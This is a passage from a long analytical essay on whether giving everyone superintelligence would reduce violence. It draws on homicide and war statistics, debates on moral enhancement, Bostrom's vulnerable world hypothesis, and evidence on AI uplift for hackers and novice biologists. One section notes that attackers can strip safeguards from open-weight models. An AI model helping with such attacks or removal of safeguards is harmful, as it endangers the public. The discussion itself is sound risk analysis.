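| 17th century | 11 |
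| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

Our World in Data (2024) has extended the series to 2023 with death records from the World Health Organization.

The medieval figures are unreliable. An estimate of 110 killings per 100,000 people a year for Oxford in the 1340s rests on four years of records from a town of about 6,000, so it represents six or seven killings a year. The historian who calculated it left out two other years with few killings because he thought their records were incomplete. In Nuremberg, the rate is at least 20 counting only the years with recorded killings, but about 7.5 when the years without any are included.

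Other errors make the Middle Ages look too peaceful. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one killing in ten brought a suspect to court, so court records can miss most killings. Better medicine doesn't explain the early decline, since doctors could do little for a serious stab wound before the late nineteenth century. Eisner argues that errors of 50 or 60 per cent hardly matter when the rate fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of its old level. He is probably right about the overall decline, because even if the true medieval rate was only 10 per 100,000 people, the twentieth-century rate was about a seventh of that.

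Most of the decline came from fewer men killing other men in public. Women were about 7 per cent of homicide victims between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, but 27 per cent in the eighteenth. The rich also became much less violent. In fourteenth-century Venice, nobles were about 4 per cent of the population but 22 per cent of recorded assailants. In Sardinia between 1767 and 1789, nobles committed homicide at about the same rate as everyone else, 37 per 100,000 a year. Eisner has only a few scattered studies of this kind, but they are some evidence against premise 5, because these nobles killed people despite having plenty to eat and more schooling than most of their neighbours.

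### Deaths in war

Pinker argues that war has declined too, at least in proportion to population. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, he estimates that war killed about 500 people per 100,000 a year in societies without a state. He puts the figure for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 60, including deaths from genocides and man-made famines. He reports that battle deaths fell from nearly 300 per 100,000 a year during the Second World War to less than one in the early 2000s.

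Pinker's ranking of atrocities changes greatly when he adjusts for world population. The Second World War killed the most people by his count, about 55 million, but it drops to ninth after the adjustment. A rebellion in eighth-century China, with 36 million deaths, ranks first. That figure comes from comparing censuses taken before and after the rebellion, and the later one probably missed many survivors because the government had lost control of much of the country. Pinker acknowledges that the figure is controversial.

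Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett support him on the more recent period. In *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (2006), they found that the risk of dying in battle fell significantly after the Second World War and again after the Cold War.

Deaths per head are the right measure of a person's chance of dying in a war, but they are less useful for deciding whether people have become more peaceful. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Because the population has grown so much, the rate would have fallen even if wars had stayed as frequent and deadly as before. Dividing by population makes more sense for homicide, since twice as many people with the same tempers should commit about twice as many murders. But a few governments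 decide whether to go to war, and their number doesn't double when the population does.

### When one war can exceed all the others

If 99 wars in 100 each killed 1,000 people and the other killed 10 million, the average would be about 101,000 deaths per war. A historian with records of only 50 wars would have a 60 per cent chance of having none of the enormous ones, and would then calculate an average of 1,000, which is a hundred times too low. If his records included exactly one enormous war, he would calculate about 201,000, which is twice too high, even though the danger is the same in both cases.

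Real wars are a bit like this. Clauset studied 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. The smallest killed 1,000 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million, roughly as many as the other 94 together. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the share killing at least x people is roughly proportional to

x^(−0.53).

Of every ten wars that kill at least 10,000 people, we should expect about three to kill at least 100,000 and one to kill at least a million. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the number of wars only to about 30 per cent, so the few largest wars cause most of the deaths. If this pattern had no upper limit, the average death toll would be infinite, but a war can't kill more people than are alive.

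The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb made this objection to Pinker in 2016, after examining the wars of the last 2,000 years. They estimated that the true average death toll was at least three times the average in the historical record. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, summarises their argument as saying that the gaps between great wars are so long that a few decades of relative peace have no statistical significance.

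Clauset tested whether the "long peace" since 1945 could be luck. He kept the starting dates of the 95 wars in his data but gave each war a death toll drawn at random from the real ones. He repeated this many times to produce imaginary histories in which the danger of war never changed. About 62 per cent of them contained a period as quiet as 1940 to 2003, which saw only five new wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths. He calculated that the quiet pattern would have to last roughly another century before it counted as good evidence of a change, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all.

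Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, had already concluded that the likelihood of a large war between states had not changed in 200 years. His test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because with so few large wars to study, it could easily miss a real improvement. In the later paper he accepts that he can rule out only a dramatic improvement.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also rejected the idea that war is disappearing. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he separated how often countries start conflicts from how deadly those conflicts become. He found that countries used force against each other more often during the Cold War and much less often after it ended. But he found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less likely to grow into catastrophes.

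Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from nearly the same data. They used the death tolls of all 95 wars instead of concentrating on the largest, and estimated that the pattern was most likely to have changed in 1950. Nygård told Science Norway (*The world has become more peaceful*) that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it.

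The date is uncertain. Hjort told Science Norway that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, and an earlier analysis by the same group, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, put it in 1965. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020) found several changes, including one before and one after the world wars. If the danger of war has changed more than once, it could change again. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) calls the idea of a long peace somewhat Eurocentric, and Clauset notes that wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia as Europe became calmer.

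Both sides could be partly right. The typical war between states has probably become smaller since about 1950, but we would need a much longer record to know whether a third world war has become less likely. People have mistaken a quiet period for a trend before. In 1858, three years before the American Civil War began, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that anybody could see war was declining. He cited the nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War and credited the decline to the growth of knowledge.

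### The latest figures

The global homicide rate is still falling. It was 6.9 per 100,000 people in 2000 and 5.8 in 2021, according to Professional Security, a trade magazine reporting on a study by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). A more recent United Nations text, quoted by the website Human Progress, puts the rate at 5.9 in 2015 and 5.1 in 2024, a fall of 14 per cent. These are estimates, because UNODC builds its world total from whatever figures governments send it, as its *Intentional Homicide* (2026) explains.

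War has been getting worse. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), which summarises the university's yearly count of organised violence, lists 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since 1946, when the data begin. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023. The number of conflicts can exaggerate the trend, because one country can be in several at once. DW, the German broadcaster, gives the example of Israel, which was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran, and against the Houthis in Yemen.

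But deaths from organised violence rose too, from 187,000 in 2024 to about 244,600 in 2025, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people that year alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. Another 76,500 died in attacks on civilians, many of them in massacres after a paramilitary force captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

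The total is about 3 deaths per 100,000 people, which is still far below the rates of the 1940s. In most years, murder still kills more people than organised violence does. According to the UN Information Service (2023), murder killed more people in 2021 than armed conflict and terrorism combined. In 2024 it killed roughly 415,000 people, more than twice as many as organised violence. Over the last decade the two have moved in opposite directions, so a fall in one doesn't reliably indicate a fall in the other.

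### Violence that nobody counted

Homicide rates are reliable partly because they count only killings, which leaves out much other violence. In her 2018 article *The Rise and Rise of Sexual Violence*, the historian Joanna Bourke criticised Pinker for playing down some kinds of harm and overlooking new ones. He had relied on American surveys in which rape fell by about 80 per cent between the early 1970s and 2008. Surveys and police records count only attacks that victims are willing to report and that the law or the interviewer recognises as rape. In England, for example, a husband could legally rape his wife until 1991, so for centuries the criminal statistics contained almost none of these attacks.

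Such gaps can also make violence appear to rise. Police in England and Wales recorded more than three times as many rapes in 2019 as in 2012, largely because more victims came forward and officers recorded more of their reports. Bourke's criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims that sexual violence has risen or fallen. It casts much less doubt on the long decline in homicide, because killing one's wife was already a crime when marital rape was still legal.

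Eisner's series also leaves out deaths in war, executions and other killing by governments. A country could therefore have a very low homicide rate while its government was murdering millions of people.

### What came before the schools

Pinker attributes the decline in violence partly to reason, but he also gives much of the credit to commerce, the growing influence of women and the state's monopoly on force. The timing of the decline helps to tell these explanations apart.

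Improved reasoning is a poor explanation for the largest part of the decline in violence. In England, the homicide rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to about 2 in the early nineteenth. Parliament made schooling compulsory only in 1880, and the IQ gains that Flynn noticed came in the twentieth century. The moral Flynn effect therefore came too late to explain most of the decline. Literacy did rise during that decline, which may have helped, but Eisner treats early schooling mainly as a source of discipline.

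Longer lives and greater wealth also came after much of the decline in violence. *Modernity Strikes Back?* (Eisner, 2008) notes that in 1850 European life expectancy was still only about 40, barely higher than in earlier centuries, and that much of the population struggled to get enough to eat. By then, murder had already become far less common in most of northern Europe. People can evidently become much less violent while they are still poor, badly educated and likely to die young. This suggests that something other than premises 2, 4 and 5 caused most of the decline.

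The state is a more promising explanation. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher stabbed another butcher to death for insulting his family. The judges called it an honourable manslaughter, and the killer paid a fine and went on living respectably. During the sixteenth century, courts across Europe began to punish such killings as crimes instead of arranging compensation between families. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in 1939 that people learned to restrain themselves as rulers took control of violence and trade made people more dependent on each other.

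Places with more police did not reliably have fewer murders. Some Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 people and stayed violent, while homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government. Eisner suspects that people's trust in the state mattered more than its power to punish them. People who expect a fair hearing in court have less need to defend their reputations with violence.

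Commerce fits the geography of the decline in violence fairly well, since England and the Netherlands were great trading countries and became peaceful early. But they were also mainly Protestant and unusually literate, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Eisner also gives weight to Protestantism, which taught people to examine their consciences, and to a growing belief that a person's worth did not depend on his family's honour.

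Better treatment of women should mainly reduce violence against women, but most of the early decline was in other kinds of violence. In England between the 1860s and 1900, the rate at which men murdered their wives stayed about the same while other murders fell. Respect for women could still have helped indirectly, because men who spend their evenings with their families aren't out getting into tavern fights.

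### The rise after 1960

Between the 1880s and the 1950s, the average homicide rate in nine European countries fell from about 2.4 to 0.8 per 100,000. Schooling, incomes and life expectancy were all rising, so this period fits the moral-improvement argument well. But Eisner found that the homicide rate across 14 countries then rose from an average low of 0.71 around 1960 to a high of 1.78 around 1992. Robbery rose much more. In England and Wales, the risk of being murdered grew five- to sevenfold for men between 20 and 40.

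People were still becoming richer, living longer and staying in school for more years. If IQ scores kept rising by three points a decade, they rose by nearly ten points over the period. A rough upper guess, based on the comparison of Swedish brothers, is that ten points should reduce violent convictions by about a quarter. But homicide more than doubled, even though better emergency medicine was saving many people who would once have died of their wounds. Higher scores may have prevented an even larger rise, but other causes clearly had a larger effect.

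Most of the obvious explanations for the rise don't fit the evidence. Violence began to rise more than a decade before the economic crisis of 1973, and it had fallen during the Great Depression. It rose in Sweden and Denmark, where the welfare state was growing, as well as in Britain and the United States. The post-war baby boom increased the number of young men, but adjusting for age made little difference in the two countries where Eisner could do it. Lead from petrol, which can damage children's intelligence and self-control, may have contributed. A 2022 review by Anthony Higney and colleagues estimated that falling lead pollution explained 7 to 28 per cent of the later drop in American homicide.

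Eisner's own explanation, which he calls tentative, is cultural. He thinks Europeans increasingly admired self-control, family life and respectability between about 1850 and 1950, and that from the late 1950s young people came to value self-expression and excitement more. Pinker gives a similar explanation, blaming the culture of the 1960s. A cultural change would explain why so many countries changed at once, and why the increase was mostly in young men killing each other in public while killings within families stayed level or fell slightly. The trend in family killings also fits Pinker's claim about women, who were gaining rights and jobs during these years. But we have hardly any good measures of what people admired, and it is easy to find a cultural change to match a crime trend once you know the trend.

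After about 1992, homicide fell again in the United States and most of Western Europe. Italy's rate dropped by more than 60 per cent in ten years. Rising intelligence doesn't explain this well either. In Norway, conscripts' test scores peaked among men born around 1975 and then declined, so young men were scoring lower on average while homicide was falling.

This evidence suggests that any effect of better reasoning on violence is small compared with that of whatever changed in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, but it doesn't prove that there is no effect. If Eisner is right, violence depends heavily on whether young men admire self-control, which a superintelligent adviser could encourage or undermine.

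### Orderly countries at war

Europe's homicide rates fell during the same decades that its governments fought both world wars. Germany in 1914 had some of the best universities in the world, and almost all its recruits could read. It also traded extensively with the countries it was about to fight. Eisner finds it disturbing that people who would hardly ever get into a fight can still support deportation and mass killing.

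Some of the same causes may have produced the safer streets and the larger wars. A state strong enough to stop its nobles from feuding can also tax a whole population and conscript its young men. Self-control stops a man from stabbing someone who insults him, but it also makes him a more reliable soldier. Industry and science made people richer and gave their governments machine guns, bombers and eventually nuclear weapons. So a population can become less violent in daily life while the worst war it could fight becomes much more destructive.

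A small increase in the risk of a major war can outweigh a large fall in homicide. Halving today's homicide rate would save about 200,000 lives a year. If the yearly chance of a war that killed 100 million people rose by 0.2 percentage points, the additional expected deaths would cancel that gain. The fall in homicide would be obvious within a few years, but detecting such a small change in the risk of war would take centuries of records.

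## Whether a few people could outweigh everyone else's improvement

If single individuals could kill millions, the world could become more dangerous even if almost everyone became kinder. Premise 6, that greater power to do harm does not outweigh the other gains, would then be false. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for this worry in a 2008 paper and a 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*. They were writing about drugs and genetic changes that would make people smarter, but their reasoning applies at least as well to giving everyone superintelligence.

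Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims before attacking them. In short:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it possible for small groups and even individuals to harm millions.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do this unless humanity becomes much more moral.
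4. Nobody can improve people's morals that much now, or is likely to be able to soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until moral enhancement catches up.

The words "in one respect" leave open whether progress does more good than harm overall. Persson and Savulescu want researchers to look urgently for drugs or genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think everyone should have to take such treatments if they prove safe and effective.

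### Killing and saving

Persson and Savulescu's original example was the student who shot 32 people dead at Virginia Tech in 2007. They said hardly anyone could ever save 32 lives as quickly. John Harris, a British bioethicist, calls this absurd. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all. Harris adds that giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as the shooting did.

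Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa could be a hero only because someone else had brought a bomb. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save as many. Killing is easier because a person's life depends on countless conditions, and a killer has to remove only one. Harris says a good person could save the world by stopping a bomber at the last moment, but that would save it only until the next bomber came along.

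Persson and Savulescu are right about individuals, but people who want to save lives can work together openly, with public money, and they vastly outnumber those who want to kill. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. Persson and Savulescu point out that the final campaign against it took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas starting an epidemic would take less time and less medical knowledge. Organised rescuers can achieve a great deal, but they may need years to do it, and an attacker has to succeed only once.

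### Reason or sympathy

Harris thinks the only reliable ways to make people more moral are upbringing, education and anything that improves thinking in general. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other groups, and education and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism over the past century. He also worries that a drug that dulled aggression would dull justified anger, such as anger at someone who has tortured a friend. And he thinks there is no virtue in doing good if you are not free to do anything else.

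Persson and Savulescu agree that reasoning helps, but doubt it is enough. People often know what they ought to do and don't do it, as Harris himself admits. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016), they argue that such people need stronger motives, and that psychopaths, who may know they should help others but feel no sympathy, need them most. They want a drug that makes people respond more strongly when they see a reason for sympathy, not one that makes them feel it at random. They argue that someone who took it would be no less free than a person who is already kind.

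This is again the distinction between moral judgement and moral motivation, and Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument. Their remedy is much less convincing. They suggest making men more like women in empathy and aggression, since men commit most murders. But they have no treatment that would do this, and they admit that one may come too late.

They also say that people have improved little since the time of Confucius and Socrates, at least compared with their technology. But Europe's long decline in homicide happened without any drugs. This supports Harris's view a little, though not much, since better reasoning was probably not the main cause. People can become much less violent by ordinary means, but perhaps not as fast as AI is improving.

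Harris's most damaging objection is that moral enhancement could work on nearly everybody and still fail. Persson and Savulescu say that a very few malevolent people are enough to create an unacceptable risk, yet they claim only that moral enhancement could reduce malevolence. Moral enhancement also wouldn't prevent accidents. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. Persson and Savulescu answer that they never said moral enhancement would be sufficient, only that we can't remove the danger without it.

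### Whether to hold back intelligence

Elizabeth Fenton, a bioethicist, objects that going without greater intelligence is dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, which they thought it would be almost crazy to enter. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone whose crops keep failing or whose child has an incurable disease stands to gain a great deal. Cleverer scientists might also rescue humanity from threats such as climate change. Persson and Savulescu's own proposed remedy, a pill that made people more altruistic, would itself require a lot of new science, so slowing science down would delay the pill as well as the danger.

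Persson and Savulescu reply that they want both kinds of enhancement and would steer some of the faster science towards moral improvement. Their reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't say what to do if the dangerous discoveries come first. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had found a safe and effective method, members of the public who wanted to become cleverer would have to accept moral enhancement first.

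Their plan would reduce the number of people with dangerous abilities, but even a small group of scientists can include a killer. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on vaccines at an army biodefence laboratory. Companies have already given AI to more than a billion people without asking them to become more moral first.

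Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, deny that we can improve thinking and morals separately. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until he can barely hold a conversation or run his own life. He knows more than most people, but nobody would say that his mind is flourishing. Carter and Gordon conclude that real cognitive enhancement must aim at wisdom, and most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wicked person can't have it. They also argue that we can't improve people's moral feelings without changing their thinking, because moral feelings are partly judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, involves believing that he has done wrong.

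This may be true of enhancement in Carter and Gordon's ideal sense, but a would-be poisoner needs only help with chemistry. If a machine gives him that help without changing his character, he is more dangerous, even if this doesn't count as enhancement. Persson and Savulescu can also accept that sympathy depends on beliefs. Two people can be equally sure that a stranger is suffering, yet only one of them may care enough to help. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is better than their definition. They suggest asking whether any proposed enhancement would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and whether it would make destructive technology easier to create or use.

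### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom generalises this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't uninvent a technology.

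Nuclear weapons have done harm without destroying civilization, since they require materials that are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from household objects. Governments could have banned the research, but other scientists would have rediscovered the secret. Even if only a tiny share of people wanted to destroy a city, there would have been enough of them to destroy many cities.

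Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless at least one of three present conditions changes. These conditions are that governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, that countries can't reliably solve their most serious common problems, and that people have a wide variety of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

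People's motives vary, and Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small group who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Some might act from hatred or revenge, others because of a delusion, and a few just to see what would happen. Threatening them with prison or death is little use. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group.

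Technology could also make mass killing attractive to people with ordinary motives, for example through a weapon that let whichever country struck first win safely. Moral improvement could do far more good here, because only a few leaders would need to change. Bostrom notes that such a weapon would be much less alarming if the countries that had it felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

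Bostrom thinks the general solution to the apocalyptic residual would be extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a collar of cameras and microphones, with AI watching for signs of an attack and officers ready to step in. In a thought experiment called the God Machine, Persson and Savulescu imagine a computer that reads everyone's mind and changes a person's mind just before they would commit murder. Either system might stop nearly all lone killers without making anybody more moral. But whoever controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else, so people would be more exposed to a few violent rulers. Bostrom acknowledges that such measures have serious drawbacks, which he deliberately leaves aside in his paper.

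### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose that 8 billion people have superintelligence and that one in ten million would use it to attempt a mass killing. That makes 800 people. Suppose also that each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year, whatever happens to the others. These figures are an illustration and not a forecast. With n attackers who each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

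1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 800 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^800, or 99.97 per cent. The table shows how this chance falls if there are fewer attackers or if better defences make each one less likely to succeed.

| Attackers | Chance that each succeeds in a year | Average successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 400 | 1% | 4 | 98% |
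| 80 | 1% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 8 | 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 800 | 0.1% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 8% |

Halving the number of attackers halves the average number of successful attacks. If each attack killed a thousand people, that would save about 4,000 lives a year. But the chance of at least one success in a given year falls only from 99.97 to 98 per cent, so if a single attack could end civilisation, halving the attackers would barely reduce the danger. Removing 90 per cent of the attackers cuts the chance to 55 per cent, and removing 99 per cent cuts it to 8 per cent. At 8 per cent a year, the chance of at least one success over ten years is about 55 per cent.

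Defences that make each attacker a tenth as likely to succeed help as much as removing nine attackers in ten. Doing both brings the yearly chance of a successful attack down to 8 per cent. But if moral improvement removed 90 per cent of the attackers and superintelligence made each of the others ten times as likely to succeed, there would still be an average of eight successful attacks a year. For premise 6 to be true, moral improvement and better defences together must reduce the danger faster than new abilities increase it.

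Real attackers would not succeed or fail independently. Many might rely on the same weakness, so one good defence could stop them all, or one new discovery could help them all. The world could then have more years without a successful attack, but the years with successful attacks would be worse.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without assuming how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the apocalyptic residual, and that the number needed is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Making half of them harmless would keep the world safe only if the number needed was more than 500. Each of the three ranges has a third of the probability, and 500 to 1,000 covers about three-tenths of the last range on a logarithmic scale, so halving the group removes only about a tenth of the risk. Bostrom's own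 estimate is that it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, removing 90 per cent of the group would remove a third of the risk.

But moral improvement might shrink the group by much more than half. Suppose people's willingness to kill followed a bell curve, and only the most extreme one in ten million would attempt a mass killing. If everyone became gentler by half a standard deviation, equivalent to 7 or 8 IQ points, the number of people beyond the old threshold would fall by about 94 per cent. A modest change in the average can have a large effect at the extreme, and this is the most hopeful point a defender of premise 6 can make about rare attackers.

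But the bell curve may not describe such unusual people well. A man who believes God has ordered him to end the world probably differs from his neighbours in more than how angry he is, and whatever made them gentler might not affect him at all. He is also less likely than they are to seek or take good advice.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

The clearest evidence that AI has made attackers more capable comes from hacking. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a noticeable rise since September in attacks using autonomous AI tools. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says that companies use the same kind of tool to test their own defences, and that anyone can download some of them for free. The attackers were exploiting simple, old weaknesses much faster, including some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for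 years, but they had not found new kinds. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that many attackers paired the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

The FBI has described the same change. In mid-November it warned that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) adds that AI can reduce the expertise attackers need. On 5 December the FBI warned again, of campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure that had run since at least October with limited human involvement.

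However, many of the most serious attackers are states rather than lone individuals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of the NCSC attributed 75 per cent of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that American officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China were behind several recent intrusions into government systems, including an unclassified one used by the CIA. China rejects the allegation. The threat of retaliation can usually deter governments, but it cannot deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

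The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant. In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Defenders already know how to fix most of the weaknesses, and they have AI too. In a pilot project described in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the NCSC used AI to find hundreds of possible flaws in government code. But many organisations put off basic repairs for years, perhaps because delay was less risky when attacks took more time and skill.

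Few of these attacks are violent in the sense used here, though some have hurt people. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later said that a delayed test had contributed to a patient's death. The evidence from hacking mainly shows that AI can make existing attackers faster and let less skilled people join them, but it doesn't show that more people want to kill.

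Companies can keep a dangerous ability to themselves only until open-weight models catch up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones on cybersecurity. So if a company's model refuses to help with an attack, the attacker may have to wait only about half a year for an equally capable open model, and can then remove any safeguards it has. Half a year is enough time to repair many computer systems, but probably not to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone.

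### Tests in biology

Biology matters more for mass killing, because a disease can spread far beyond the person who releases it. The evidence here is more reassuring, though it is already dated. In a trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

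People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences may have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from moderately reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. The trial therefore makes a huge benefit from those models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one that would matter in a population of billions.

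AI helped novices much more with problems they could solve on a computer. In another 2026 study, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems of this kind, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The contrast suggests that practical work, which takes skill and patience as well as knowledge, was a real obstacle in 2025. But today's models are considerably better, and neither study shows what a superintelligence could teach, or what it could do if its user could hand the practical work to a machine.

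### Skill, materials and will

Past attackers have often failed for lack of skill even when they had money and time. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, recruited trained scientists and spent years on biological weapons. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. A superintelligence could supply expert advice, so Aum's failures may be a poor guide to what a similar group could do with one.

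A lack of materials can also stop an attacker. As Bostrom points out, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody believes that any other group has ever had one. A superintelligent adviser could teach a terrorist a great deal, but it could not supply him with weapons-grade uranium. Governments can therefore keep some attacks difficult by controlling the materials, even if everyone has the knowledge. Such controls help much less when the materials are cheap and have many ordinary uses.

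Most would-be killers also lack the will or patience for a long project. Low self-control is one of the stronger predictors of political violence, and someone who can't keep a job will struggle to spend two years planning an attack. Kaczynski was unusual in combining a wish to kill with great persistence. An AI agent could make this combination more common, because it could keep working on a plan after its user had lost interest in the details. But it would also give the user more time to change his mind.

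Persson and Savulescu's example of driving suggests that few people want to kill. More than a billion people can drive, and nearly all of them could use a car to kill someone, yet deliberate car attacks are rare enough to make international news. Most of our safety from such attacks comes from other people not wanting to kill us.

Airline pilots give a rough idea of how many people might kill on a large scale if they had the means. Since 1994, investigators have blamed at least five airliner crashes on a pilot who deliberately brought the plane down, though governments dispute some of these findings. If there were about 250,000 airline pilots on average over that period, roughly one pilot in 1.5 million did this each year. That rate is uncomfortably high compared with the one in ten million assumed above, especially since airlines screen their pilots.

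Most of these pilots probably wanted to die and were already at the controls, and few would have spent months building a weapon. The comparison nevertheless suggests that the number of potential mass killers depends on how much effort mass killing takes. Superintelligence could increase that number by reducing the effort, without changing anyone's character. Airlines can watch a few hundred thousand pilots for signs of trouble, but no employer could screen 8 billion users that way.

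## Whether people with equal power would hold each other in check

Giving everyone superintelligence could be safe even if nobody became more moral, provided people could stop each other from misusing it. Mark Zuckerberg relies on this idea in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He told Axios that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when he was in the wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg thinks, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford a better lawyer. He likewise thinks that one person with a superintelligence could break into almost any computer system, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to make their systems secure.

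People would not have equal power under Zuckerberg's plan. He says those who keep criminals in check must always have more power and resources, and he expects them to have more computing power and sometimes better models. Meta would also auction extra computing power to customers, so a rich person's lawyer might spend far longer thinking about a case than the opponent's lawyer. Zuckerberg wants a government strong enough to stop any criminal and a public strong enough to stop the government. Democracies have wanted the same thing for centuries, but have relied mostly on elections, courts and constitutions.

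Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, makes a similar case from history. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that AI is more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to be afraid, but only for the Church. Within twenty years, Martin Luther was using the press to break its monopoly.

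The printing press is not a very encouraging precedent for less violence. Catholics and Protestants both had presses, and they fought each other for more than a century. The last of Germany's great religious wars, from 1618 to 1648, killed at least four million people. Printing didn't cause all of this, and it probably helped make people freer and better informed eventually, but several generations lived through the wars first.

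Naam argues in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to share, because the fear of concentrated power is based on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI is based mostly on thought experiments. A reader replied that diversity isn't good in itself, and asked him to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

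Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is a demanding condition, and it leaves out much of the violence that people could commit with AI. If a man released a disease that he had used a model to design, the model would not have acted by itself. A disease that killed one person in ten would also fall far short of causing extinction.

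### Killing by governments

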